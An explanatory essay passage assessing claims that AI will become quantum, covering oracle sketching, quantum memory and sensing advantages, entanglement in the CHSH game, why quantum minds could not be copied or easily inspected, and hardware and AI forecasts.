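The argument for using larger circuits is that larger rotations work better and a quantum circuit can describe them with few parameters. A circuit of 200 layers on 10 qubits has about 2,000 parameters, while an arbitrary rotation of that size needs about 524,000. But such a circuit can produce only a tiny fraction of those rotations, and engineers also use matrices with few parameters on classical computers. Noise is a more immediate obstacle. In simulations of a smaller language model with the chip's error rates, moving from two qubits to three raised perplexity 35-fold, and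 at four qubits the output was random. If better hardware allowed circuits too large to simulate, a classical computer could no longer train them, and the barren plateau would become a problem.

### Learning from data without storing them

In an April 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues, including Neven, Babbush and Preskill, study how much memory a quantum computer needs rather than how many steps it takes. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, replaces QRAM with a stream of random samples.

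Suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each 0 or 1, and an algorithm needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude of every entry that is 1, as a query in Grover's search does. The computer receives samples one at a time, each giving the position and value of a random entry. If the value is 1, the computer rotates that entry's amplitude by a thousandth of a half-turn. It then discards the sample, whatever its value. After a million samples, each entry has come up about 1,000 times, so the amplitudes of the 1s have made about half a turn, which reverses their sign, and those of the 0s have not rotated.

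The count for each entry varies by about 32 either way, which leaves an error of around 6 degrees in its angle. This randomness does little harm to the superposition because rotations for different entries act on different amplitudes and their errors do not build up. These errors change the probability of any final outcome by at most about 0.01, according to a bound in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026).

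An algorithm that makes several queries needs fresh samples for each query, and each query must be more accurate to keep the total error the same. Ten queries therefore take 100 times as many samples as one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth. They extend the technique from tables of bits to lists and sparse matrices, run an HHL-type algorithm, and measure the result many times to build a small classical model. The user can then apply that model to any number of new cases.

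Their theorem for classification concerns N items with D features each. A quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log D can learn to classify them from about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A classical machine cannot do this from about as many samples if its memory grows only as D^0.99, or as D to any other power below 1. If the data also keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs more than polynomially many samples. The proof assumes nothing about factoring or about BPP and BQP, and would hold even if classical computers could run every quantum algorithm in polynomial time, because it is based on how much information a machine can carry from one part of the data stream to the next.

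To prove the classical limit, Zhao and colleagues construct data whose useful information spans separate blocks of the stream. Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, point out that the samples are therefore not in random order, although they might be in practice. They prove an exponential quantum memory advantage for streams in random order, but for two mathematical search problems rather than for learning. One is the polynomial problem from decoded quantum interferometry, restricted to polynomials with very few coefficients compared with the number of points.

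Zhao and colleagues also estimated the memory savings on real data. One task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, and another was to find the main pattern of variation in the gene activity (RNA) of individual blood cells. For the same accuracy, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. The classical streaming methods they tested had to store about 10,000 times as many numbers as the quantum method needed qubits, and methods that keep the whole dataset had to store about a million times as many. They calculated the quantum figures from classical simulations and the method's convergence guarantees, because nobody can run such deep circuits yet. They left comparisons with classical methods designed for these datasets to future work.

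### What oracle sketching does not do

A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each and fit easily on a phone. A quantum computer would save an enormous percentage of that memory, but hardly anyone would pay for one to save so few megabytes.

The method also saves no time unless the classical machine is short of memory. The quantum computer must process every sample, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory for the data takes a similar number of steps and may well be faster in practice. For a table with a million entries, ten queries and a total error of 0.1, Gülbahar's bound requires about 20 billion samples. Each sample needs a rotation that acts on a single entry out of a million, which takes about 20 Toffoli gates. At 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate, processing all the samples would take around two years.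 Many of the rotations could run in parallel, which would shorten this time, but a classical computer could store the whole table in 125 kilobytes.

In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (September 2026), Markidis finds that the main practical obstacle is that the qubits must keep their state for as long as data keep arriving, and each new sample must be able to control a program that is already running. Most quantum computers today accept a finished program and return the results later, so he tried preparing the samples in advance on a classical computer, for a task that matches related DNA sequences. This gives the same quantum operation but loses the memory advantage, because the classical computer has to store the program.

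The method needed fewer samples than expected. It found a related sequence 99 per cent of the time with about half as many samples as there were short DNA fragments in the dataset. But the circuits were still far too long. A nine-qubit version with 1,024 samples needed about 398,000 two-qubit gates after simplification, which would produce some 300 errors in each run at Helios's error rate.

The theorems also cover a narrow range of methods: solving linear equations, classifying data into two groups with a flat boundary, and finding the main direction in which data vary. Statisticians use these methods routinely, but modern AI depends on networks with many nonlinear layers. Zhao and colleagues expect similar advantages for optimisation and differential equations, but have not shown one for training deep networks.

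### When memory is scarce enough

A saving in memory would matter if data arrived faster than anyone could store them and could not be collected again. Zhao and colleagues suggest particle colliders and telescopes that survey the whole sky as examples. These are plausible because such experiments already throw away much of what they record. But the method needs the same information to arrive repeatedly, and replaying it from storage would use the memory the method is meant to save.

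Gülbahar proposes another case. Sensors scattered over a disaster area each report their status and then erase it. An aerial survey later shows which sensors are neighbours, and the user wants to know how often neighbouring sensors disagree. A quantum receiver needs a number of qubits proportional to log N for N sensors, while every classical receiver needs at least about √N bits. The separation is exponential, but √N grows slowly. The paper describes a classical method that needs about √N log N bits, or roughly 5 megabytes for a trillion sensors, ignoring constant factors.

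The control equipment also needs memory. *Quantum Information Supremacy*, a blog post by Aaronson, describes an experiment on a Quantinuum machine in which 12 qubits performed a task that requires at least 62 bits with any classical method. Craig Gidney replied in the comments that recording the positions of the 12 ions would alone take 384 bits, more than the 382 known to be enough for the whole task. This objection matters little for Aaronson's purpose, which was to test quantum mechanics, but it is decisive for someone choosing a computer until the problem is large enough for the qubits to save more memory than their control equipment uses. Aaronson's team calculated that 26 qubits would match about a million classical bits, but loading an arbitrary state of that size would take tens of millions of gates.

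A further weakness of quantum memory for AI is that reading it uses it up. In *Four Ways to Stream*, Voronova (2026) studies problems in which a computer must answer m questions about data it has already received. She proves that for one such problem the number of qubits must grow in proportion to m, unless the data keep arriving so that the computer can rebuild its quantum state between questions. A language model reads its weights again for every token it produces, so its memory shortage is the kind that a quantum state is worst at relieving.

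### Whether quantum hardware would cut AI's energy use

Spiropulu and Neven suggest that quantum computers may one day curb the rising cost of training. They estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a nuclear power station produces in ten hours. They are optimistic mainly because a quantum computer could hold vast amounts of training data in superposition.

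Error correction makes each step on a quantum computer use a lot of energy, so the machine saves energy overall only if it needs far fewer steps than a conventional computer. The one training scheme with a full resource estimate falls far short of this. A machine that drew one watt for the 10²⁰ seconds at Wolf and colleagues' crossover would use about as much electricity as the world generates in a year. The algorithm that Spiropulu and Neven have in mind would do far better in theory, but it depends on QRAM, which nobody knows how to build and whose energy use is therefore unknown. Oracle sketching avoids QRAM but does not reduce the number of steps.

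Quantum computers would help even less with running a trained model. The Llama experiment had to repeat every small rotation 8,192 times to read the result, and a model made of such parts would need a similar readout at each layer. Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary chips can still become about 70 times more efficient. An AI company that wants to reduce its electricity bill has much better reasons to invest in those improvements than in quantum hardware.

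## What entanglement adds to experiments and to coordination

The learning methods discussed so far start from data stored as bits, whereas experiments on atoms or photons start from quantum states, and measuring a state to turn it into bits destroys most of the information it contained. A laboratory that could store the states and measure several of them jointly would need exponentially fewer runs to answer some questions. Unlike the speed-up for factoring, this advantage doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about classical computers, because a conventional laboratory doesn't collect the necessary information in that many runs and computing can't recover it.

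### Measuring two copies together

An experimenter can measure a qubit in three basic ways, called X, Y and Z, and each destroys the information that the other two would have given. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) describes a learning task based on this conflict. Each run produces the same unknown state of n qubits, which depends on a hidden pattern that labels every qubit X, Y, Z or "ignore". If the experimenter measures all the X, Y and Z qubits in the way their labels specify, the number of 1s among them is even 97.5 per cent of the time for half of the states, and odd 97.5 per cent of the time for the other half. A single mismatch makes even and odd equally likely, so the experimenter learns nothing from that run. After all the measurements, the experimenter sees two patterns and has to say which is the real one.

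A typical pattern for 20 qubits labels 15 of them X, Y or Z. An experimenter who measures one copy at a time with random settings matches all 15 in about one run in 14 million (3¹⁵). Better settings exist, but Huang and colleagues prove that for n qubits, any strategy that measures one copy at a time needs a number of runs that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ.

No measurement reveals both the X value and the Z value of one qubit. But with two copies of the state, a joint measurement on the same qubit from each copy, called a Bell measurement, can reveal whether their X values agree and whether their Z values agree. The two comparisons can be made at once because changing the order of an X and a Z operation reverses a sign, and doing so on two qubits reverses it twice, which leaves it unchanged. The results also determine whether the Y values agree.

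The experimenter makes this measurement on all n pairs and stores the results. To test a pattern later, a computer counts the disagreements among the qubits labelled X, Y or Z. The count is even about 95 per cent of the time if the pattern is the real one, and half the time if it is wrong. A few pairs of copies are therefore enough to choose between two patterns, however many qubits there are.

Huang and colleagues ran the task on Google's Sycamore chip, with 20 qubits for one copy and 20 as memory for the other. A classical neural network, trained on simulated results for fewer than eight qubits, made the predictions. *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* (McClean and Huang, 2022) reports that at 20 qubits the joint method needed 10,000 times fewer measurements to be right 70 per cent of the time. *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (Liu, Brunel and colleagues,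 2025) puts the same gain at about 100,000 times. At ten qubits or more, the conventional runs never reached 70 per cent within 5,000 attempts, so the comparison at 20 qubits uses a calculated figure for the conventional method.

The team also ran random programs of up to 1,388 gates. Half of the programs had time-reversal symmetry. A learning algorithm without labelled examples could tell the two kinds apart using data from joint measurements, but not using conventional data.

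A related theorem shows that learning a property of a noisy state's main component takes at least about 2^(n/2) single-copy runs, but only a fixed number with joint measurements. Dequantization does not remove this advantage, because Tang's methods need a table of data, and filling it in for an unknown state would take exponentially many measurements.

In all these tests, the chip itself prepared the "unknown" states and the researchers pretended not to know them. McClean and Huang call the experiment "contrived" for this reason.

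### What simple measurements already reveal

The hidden pattern is hard to find because it involves most of the qubits at once. But many properties that matter to physicists involve only a few particles. The energy of a simple magnet, for example, is a sum of contributions from single atoms and neighbouring pairs. Randomly chosen settings match both labels for a given pair in one run out of nine, however large the magnet is.

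*Predicting Features of Quantum Systems from Very Few Measurements* (Huang and Kueng, 2019) turned this idea into a general method. The experimenter measures each copy in a random way and stores the setting and the result. A computer can later estimate many different properties from this record, called a classical shadow. The number of measurements grows only as the logarithm of the number of properties, so predicting a million properties takes about twice as many measurements as predicting a thousand. The number doesn't depend on the size of the system as long as a technical measure of each property's size stays below a fixed limit, which excludes the long hidden patterns. *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements* (2020) describes a version with random X, Y and Z settings that existing quantum hardware can run.

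Classical programs can also learn from such records. Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021), in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, proved that these programs can efficiently predict ground-state properties of materials they have not seen. The new material must be in the same phase as the training examples and have a gap between its two lowest energy levels. Under widely accepted assumptions, no classical program can achieve the same guarantee without data. *Information-theoretic bounds on quantum advantage in machine learning* (2021) shows that a classical learner needs only a modest number of experiments if its predictions have to be accurate only on average, not in every case.

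### Moving states from sensor to processor

To make joint measurements on quantum states from nature, a laboratory needs a sensor that captures a state without measuring it, a link that moves the state into a processor, and a memory that holds it until the next copy arrives. The link is hard to build because sensors and processors often work at very different energies. A photon of visible light has about 100,000 times the energy of the microwave photons that superconducting qubits absorb. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that the technology for this link, called transduction, is still missing and say that Google has funded research on it.

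Error correction inside the processor would not be enough. *Noisy Quantum Learning Theory* (Cotler, Gong and Kannan, 2025) points out that a state from nature does not arrive in an error-correcting code, so the processor cannot in general correct errors made at the link. Suppose the transfer weakens the signal from each qubit by a tenth. The joint measurement uses two copies, so a hidden pattern with 15 labelled qubits keeps 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent, of its signal. The number of runs then rises by a factor of about 560, which is still small compared with 14 million. With 150 labelled qubits, the factor is more than 10²⁷, and neither method is practical.

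Cotler and colleagues prove that noise has a similar effect on a standard test of whether a state is pure or completely random. Joint measurements on two copies need only a fixed number of samples without noise, but the number grows exponentially after a single layer of noise. The advantage can survive if the system has a structure that resists noise, but their main example is a simplified model of a black hole.

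Errors in the memory are easier to reduce, because the experimenter controls how the memory stores its half of an entangled pair. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory*, tested how good the memory has to be, using nine entangled pairs on a superconducting chip. They sent one qubit of each pair through an unknown process and deliberately weakened two of the three kinds of signal in the stored qubit. The joint method needed about a twentieth as many runs as learning without a memory when 88 per cent of those signals survived, but more than twice as many when 56 per cent survived. Adding pairs increased the method's advantage when more than about 64 per cent survived and reduced it when less did. Simple error-correcting codes lowered the quality of memory required.

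### What sensors had achieved by 2026

Some experiments avoid the transfer by using the same hardware throughout. Liu and colleagues studied a random process that disturbs light across 100 successive time slots. They entangled the light in each slot with a reference beam and measured the two together afterwards. This took less than 15 minutes. Extrapolating from smaller tests, they estimate that a conventional method would need more than twenty million years. Their provable advantage is in a 120-slot guessing game, which the entangled method won 56 per cent of the time. A conventional method would need at least 1.6 billion times as many samples to do as well.

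Kannan, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit*, needed only one qubit, attached to a metal cavity that detects microwaves. The signal gave the cavity random pushes, and the task was to find fine ripples in their distribution, which an ordinary sensor blurs. Compared with conventional sensors of equal energy, the qubit cut the number of measurements ten-million-fold, to about 100. A conventional sensor could catch up, though, with only a polynomial increase in energy.

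Grover's search may also be more useful in a sensor than in a computer, because sensing is often limited by the signal rather than by computing time. In *Quantum Computing Enhanced Sensing*, Allen, Machado and colleagues (2025) consider how to detect a weak oscillating field of unknown frequency. A conventional sensor tests narrow frequency bands one at a time, whereas their sensor tests all of them in superposition. For 10,000 bands, this shortens the search roughly a hundredfold, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no quantum method can do substantially better.

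*Experimental quantum-computing-enhanced sensing using Grover's algorithm* (Ouellet, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version with one qubit and a cavity. The device needed up to 18 times less signal with Grover's algorithm than without it, but did worse with the algorithm for frequency ranges narrower than about 10 megahertz. The signal also had to arrive at known times and repeat as often as necessary, which many natural signals do not.

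The researchers generated the signals themselves in all of these experiments. Most uses in the search for dark matter are still proposals. Spiropulu and Neven report that prototype detectors for axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter, already use superconducting qubits to reduce noise. Kannan and colleagues have only simulated the further step of processing the detected states on a quantum computer, and they found a quadratic rather than exponential gain for axions.

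Spiropulu and Neven also propose quantum sensors for the Future Circular Collider, which CERN is considering building. They expect these sensors to record fainter signals and to locate particles more precisely in space and time. Neither benefit would require a quantum computer.

### The CHSH game

Entanglement can also help partners coordinate when they can't communicate. The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. A referee sends one random bit to Alice and another to Bob, who are too far apart to exchange messages in time. Each replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ.

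Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can win at most 75 per cent of rounds, which they can do by always replying 0. To win whenever at least one of them receives a 0, Alice's reply to 0 must match Bob's replies to both 0 and 1, and Bob's reply to 0 must match both of hers. All four replies are then the same, so they lose when both receive a 1. Sharing random numbers doesn't raise the limit, because it only lets them switch between plans.

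Now suppose they share a pair of photons like those in Feynman's lecture. The photons take matching beams with probability cos² of the angle between the two crystals. Alice sets her crystal to 0° if she receives a 0 and to 45° if she receives a 1. Bob sets his to 22.5° for a 0 and to −22.5° for a 1. Each replies according to the beam their photon takes.

| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Angle between crystals | Replies must | Chance of winning |
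|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5° | Match | 85.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 22.5° | Match | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 22.5° | Match | 85.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 67.5° | Differ | 85.4% |

They win about 854 of 1,000 rounds instead of 750. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy can do better. Neither player sends the other a message. Bob's photon is equally likely to take either beam whichever angle Alice chooses, so he can't learn anything about her bit from his results alone.

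### Whether entangled AI agents would coordinate better

Spiropulu and Neven suggest that entanglement could help players coordinate in bridge or blackjack, and traders on distant stock exchanges. The CHSH game shows that such gains are possible, but few practical tasks meet the requirements. Each agent must have information that the other lacks, and must act before a message from the other could arrive. The reward must depend on both pieces of information in a way that no plan made in advance can fully satisfy. The agents also need a supply of entangled qubits, because each round uses up a pair.

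If the agents can send even one bit, they can win every round of the CHSH game without entanglement. If they only need to make the same choice, they can agree on it beforehand or share a list of random numbers. This is especially easy for AI agents, since copies of one model can run the same program with the same random numbers and predict each other exactly. An optical fibre could carry a message to the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so agents that take longer than that to decide could usually communicate instead.

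High-speed trading is a more plausible use, because light takes about four milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York and trading programs can act faster than that. But the profit would still have to depend on events in both cities in a way that entanglement can exploit. Entanglement helps in bridge and blackjack only because their rules restrict what players may tell each other. Agents on Earth and Mars, several light-minutes apart, often couldn't wait for a message, but they would have to keep their entangled qubits intact until they needed them.

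Spiropulu and Neven also propose that data centres send each other quantum states, which could greatly reduce communication for some classification and training tasks. Holevo's bound limits this reduction to cases where the receiver needs only a small amount of information from a large message. If data centres had to exchange complete lists of updated weights, sharing entanglement in advance could at most halve the number of qubits they sent.

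### A superintelligence with only classical instruments

Spiropulu and Neven argue that when time for collecting data is limited, some aspects of the physical world are invisible without a quantum computer. This is true of the hidden patterns. If finding one takes 2ⁿ runs and a laboratory does a million runs per second, a 20-qubit pattern takes about a second and a 60-qubit pattern takes more than 36,000 years. A superintelligence measuring one copy at a time could not avoid this exponential growth in runs, because the proof covers every strategy.

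How much this would hold back its science depends on how often such patterns matter in nature. Cotler and colleagues find that the complicated many-particle features behind the largest quantum advantages are the most vulnerable to noise, so they are probably rare in warm, disordered matter. Physicists discovered quantum mechanics and the Higgs boson from classical records. A superintelligence with the same kinds of instruments could probably learn most of what there is to know about ordinary materials and living things. It would be at a greater disadvantage in studying well-isolated quantum systems, including quantum computers, and in searching for very weak signals.

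A digital superintelligence could avoid this disadvantage by using quantum instruments, without running on quantum hardware itself. In the Sycamore experiment, the quantum chip stored the states and measured them jointly, and a classical neural network computed the answer.

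## Whether advanced AI will become quantum, and which technology comes first

The prediction that AI will become quantum could mean that a digital AI will use a quantum computer as a tool, sending it a program to factor a number or simulate a molecule and getting ordinary bits back. It could also mean that an AI's own memory and reasoning will be quantum states. A quantum tool would have few drawbacks for an AI beyond the expense of using it, but a quantum mind would lose several of the advantages that Bostrom saw in digital minds.

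### Quantum tools and quantum minds

*Quantum AGI* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) classifies artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as versatile as a person) by hardware and algorithm.

| | Classical algorithm | Quantum algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Classical hardware** | Today's kind of AI | A simulated quantum AI, usually far too slow |
| **Quantum hardware** | A classical AI on an expensive machine | An AI whose own state is quantum |

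An AI with a quantum tool belongs in the top left corner. In Perrier and Bennett's model, such an agent can prepare quantum states and read measurement results, but it never stores qubits itself.

Whether developers can save an AI's state depends on whether the information that lasts from one step of its reasoning to the next is digital or quantum. A digital AI could call a quantum computer a thousand times a second and still hold all its information in bits between calls, so its developers could save that information at any time. They could not do this if its memories of the previous day were stored in entangled qubits.

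### Why quantum states cannot be copied

The no-cloning theorem holds because a quantum operation acts on each part of a superposition separately, and the results add up. Suppose a copier takes a qubit and a blank qubit, and correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. If the first qubit has amplitude 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, the copier must produce 00 with amplitude 0.6 and 11 with amplitude 0.8, but two real copies would have amplitude 0.36 for 00, 0.48 for each of 01 and 10, and 0.64 for 11.

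| Outcome | Two real copies | Output of the copier |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 01 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The copier has made an entangled pair, and neither qubit has the original state on its own. Any other design fails too, because a device that correctly copies two different definite states must turn a superposition of them into an entangled pair.

Anyone who knows how a quantum state was made can still make another, so running the same program again could duplicate a quantum mind that had only just started. This gets harder as the mind gains experience, because measurement results are random. If its history included 100 measurements, each with two equally likely results, a rerun would give the same results about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The rerun would also need fresh copies of any quantum states the mind had received from outside.

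### What a quantum mind would give up

Developers could not back up such a mind by storing copies, as they could with a digital mind, which can be restored from a single surviving copy. Error correction protects it when a few qubits fail, but not when the whole machine is lost. Spreading the encoded state over several sites would let it survive the loss of some of them. However, no code can make every half of the sites enough to rebuild the state, because two separate halves could then each produce a copy.

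Quantum teleportation could still move a quantum mind to another data centre. Two machines that share entangled pairs can transfer a quantum state by sending two classical bits per qubit. The transfer destroys the original, so the mind could not run in both places at once.

A quantum AI would also be difficult to inspect. The state of fifty qubits can have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, but measuring it yields at most fifty bits. Recording even one bit per amplitude would therefore take more than twenty trillion copies of the state, and the developers would have only one. They could safely make measurements whose results are almost certain in advance, as error correction does, because these barely disturb the state. But such measurements would be least useful for discovering something unexpected about what the AI believes or intends.

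A quantum AI would have the same trouble with its own internal state. Perrier and Bennett compare it with AIXI, an idealised classical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI plans by copying its memory into a scratch area and exploring possible futures there. A quantum agent could not copy an unknown internal state in this way. It also could not read out its own quantum program, edit it and write it back, as a self-improving digital program normally would. It could change itself only by applying quantum operations to a state it could not fully read.

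Perrier's *Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence* (2025) gives a more formal version. It describes an agent by a Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy that determines how the system changes, with separate terms for functions such as learning, reasoning and recursion. In a quantum agent, the order of two operations can affect the result. Learning from a piece of evidence may disturb the evidence, and the truth of one proposition may depend on which others the agent has already measured.

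Perrier's model of recursion puts every step of a computation into one superposition and labels each step with a time on an internal clock. If the agent measures the clock to check its progress, the superposition collapses to a single step. Perrier notes that extra qubits might reduce this problem. He chose the terms to illustrate possible differences, so the model does not show how much those differences would handicap a working AI.

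One clear benefit of a quantum mind would be that thieves could not copy it either. But an AI can get nearly all the known quantum speed-ups by keeping its memories, goals and code in bits and using quantum states only during a calculation. Unless someone finds a task that requires a mind to have long-lived quantum memories, engineers have little reason to give up the ability to copy and edit an AI.

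### Spiropulu and Neven's argument

Spiropulu and Neven end their essay with a general argument that does not depend on any particular algorithm:

1. Matter has to represent any information that a system processes.
2. The laws of physics therefore determine which operations are possible.
3. Those laws allow quantum operations, which are richer than classical ones.
4. The most advanced AI will eventually use the richest operations that physics allows.
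5. So AI will become quantum, and they predict that this will happen by its hundredth year.

They do not name a calendar year. Their timeline of AI begins in 1950, which would put the deadline at 2050, but counting from the 1956 workshop that named the field would put it at 2056.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the fourth. Engineers often leave useful physical possibilities unused because of the resources they require. Physics allows reversible computing, for example, yet commercial chips still erase bits constantly. Quantum operations are at a much bigger disadvantage. Babbush and colleagues put the gap between a quantum gate and a classical one at about a factor of ten billion in hardware and time.

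A richer set of operations also helps only with tasks that can exploit it. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy algorithms with a quantum advantage in scaling, and report that a competition for useful ones drew 320 entries. But their table of machine-learning methods has many caveats, including that speed-ups beyond quadratic are established only for very specific optimisation problems, and that nobody has shown a practical advantage in generating images or video. One of the larger speed-ups is for finding hidden shifts between patterns, but they write that it is unclear whether this problem occurs naturally.

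They also think it plausible that a quantum AI would beat a purely classical one at chess or Go. With the figures used earlier, a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up needs almost three hours to catch up with a single classical processor, longer than a chess player usually gets for a whole game.

They argue from history that hardware has driven most of AI's progress. The perceptron of 1957 was already a network of simple artificial neurons, but such networks became powerful only when computers could train large ones on large datasets. They expect quantum hardware to continue the trend as ordinary chips approach their limits. The history does show that more computation helps, but a quantum computer would provide less of it for ordinary training. No known quantum training method would be practical for networks like today's.

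How likely the prediction is depends on what "quantum AI" means. Spiropulu and Neven define it in their abstract as AI "with access to quantum computational resources". By that definition, AI could become quantum with almost no further progress. Amazon's cloud service has offered a 256-qubit machine, Aquila, since 2022, and a digital AI agent with an account could send it a job today. AI systems of the 2050s will also quite likely use quantum computers routinely for chemistry and physics.

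Elsewhere in the essay they imagine something closer to a quantum mind, with vast stores of human knowledge held in quantum states. This would require QRAM, and nobody could copy the knowledge without keeping a classical original. Their fourth premise gives no reason to expect such a mind, because an AI can use the richest operations available without storing everything it knows in quantum states.

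### Aaronson's view

Scott Aaronson, who has spent his career on quantum computing, expects much less from it. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a talk for students at MIT, he says the key ideas and components for a reliable quantum computer now exist. He calls the remaining engineering "staggeringly hard" and says it might take a few years or more than a decade, but he expects it to succeed.

He is less hopeful about what people will do with quantum computers. The two biggest applications are still the ones known in the 1990s, simulating quantum physics and breaking public-key encryption. He describes the speed-ups for optimisation and machine learning as mostly "either modest or specialized or speculative". Better simulations might lead to better batteries or solar cells, though he warns that getting from understanding a material to using it is a long process. The application that excites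 him most is proving wrong the people who said quantum computers were impossible.

When asked to imagine 2050, Aaronson soon moves from quantum computing to AI. He thinks his friends are probably right to be terrified of what AI may do within 5, 10 or 20 years. He discusses very good and very bad outcomes of superintelligence, none of which involve quantum computers.

Despite their difference in tone, Aaronson, Spiropulu and Neven all expect large quantum computers to work and to be useful for simulating nature. They disagree mainly about whether researchers will find many more applications. The list has grown slowly in thirty years, which supports Aaronson's doubts, but researchers have never had a large quantum computer on which to test ideas they cannot prove will work.

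### Roadmaps and forecasts

Several companies plan to deliver the first error-corrected machines before 2030. QuEra (2026), which builds computers from neutral atoms, plans to offer one called Libra through Amazon's cloud in 2028. QuEra (2026) has also described a successor with more than 20,000 physical qubits. Quantinuum, which built Helios, expects its fault-tolerant machine Apollo by 2029, according to the Czech site Lupa.cz.

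| Target | System | Planned capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | QuEra's Libra | Over 256 logical qubits and about a million reliable operations |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Research on deep learning and alignment |
| 2028 to 2029 | QuEra's next machine | Over 1,000 logical qubits and about a billion reliable operations |
| By 2029 | Quantinuum's Apollo | Universal computation with error correction |
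| About 2050 to 2056 | Spiropulu and Neven's quantum AI | AI with access to quantum computing |

A million operations is too few for many of the most promising quantum applications, which need thousands of logical qubits and between a billion and a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations, according to *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026). Gidney's attack on 2,048-bit RSA needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, so even QuEra's second machine couldn't run it. The company figures are also targets for machines that don't exist yet, and hardware schedules often slip.

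OpenAI's date comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which mainly covers a November 2026 report by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

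In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from the report puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Also, an automated researcher would not necessarily be a superintelligence. The dates for AI are therefore at least as uncertain as those for quantum hardware.

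AI that outperforms human experts in most intellectual work will probably arrive before quantum computers that are useful for AI. A delay of a few years in AI would not change this, because the first error-corrected quantum computers will be too small for most known applications and have no known use in training large models. For quantum computers to come first, AI progress would have to slow sharply while quantum engineering stayed on schedule. Even then, they would help scientists with certain simulations but would not supply anything a superintelligence is known to need.

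### How AI already helps to build quantum computers

AI may also determine how soon large quantum computers arrive. For example, Google's AlphaQubit decodes the results of error checks using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers trained it on simulated quantum programs with inserted errors, which they could generate in any quantity, and then refined it with data from a real chip. Spiropulu and Neven report that AlphaQubit made fewer errors than the best methods designed by people.

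Decoders must also be fast. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) describes a neural decoder from an April preprint by Mikhail Lukin, Susanne Yelin and colleagues. The decoder reduced error rates by up to a factor of 17 compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster.

AI also helps with routine laboratory work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, Claude wrote software that recovers a laser on a QuEra test system, a job that can take an expert five to ten minutes. The software is an ordinary control program that runs without AI. Google's team is exploring AI for chip design, and Spiropulu and Neven also recommend it for tuning processors and inspecting the wafers they are made from.

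The largest recent gains are in the design of programs. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports a project with Harvard and QuEra in which the model Claude Mythos 5 redesigned eight components of quantum algorithms. Claude received a plain-language description of each task and wrote its designs as Python programs. A separate program checked each design and scored it by multiplying its qubit count by its Toffoli gate count, and Claude used the score to improve its next attempt.

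In seven of the eight tasks, Claude reduced both the qubit count and the gate count compared with the best published designs. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* gives reductions in the combined score from 4.1-fold, for a chemistry routine, to more than 9,100-fold, for a decoder used in decoded quantum interferometry. That decoder now needs 2,395 qubits instead of about 190,000, a 79-fold reduction, so its gate count must have fallen about 115-fold.

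The eighth task was division in modular arithmetic, the part of breaking elliptic-curve codes that takes the most computing resources. A quantum program cannot simply erase its intermediate results, so earlier versions of the method kept a record of every choice they made to reverse the calculation later. Claude looked for a way to work out each choice from the numbers that remained. Its first rules worked for small numbers but failed at 256 bits. After 53 hours, with occasional prompts from the researchers to think more broadly, Claude found a rule that worked and proved the key mathematical statements in Lean.

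*Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ, compares one of the resulting designs with two earlier ones. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

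Claude's design needs about one-seventeenth as many gates as Luo's and only 12 per cent more qubits. But Schrottenloher's earlier design has a better combined score, so Claude's is an improvement mainly for machines short of qubits.

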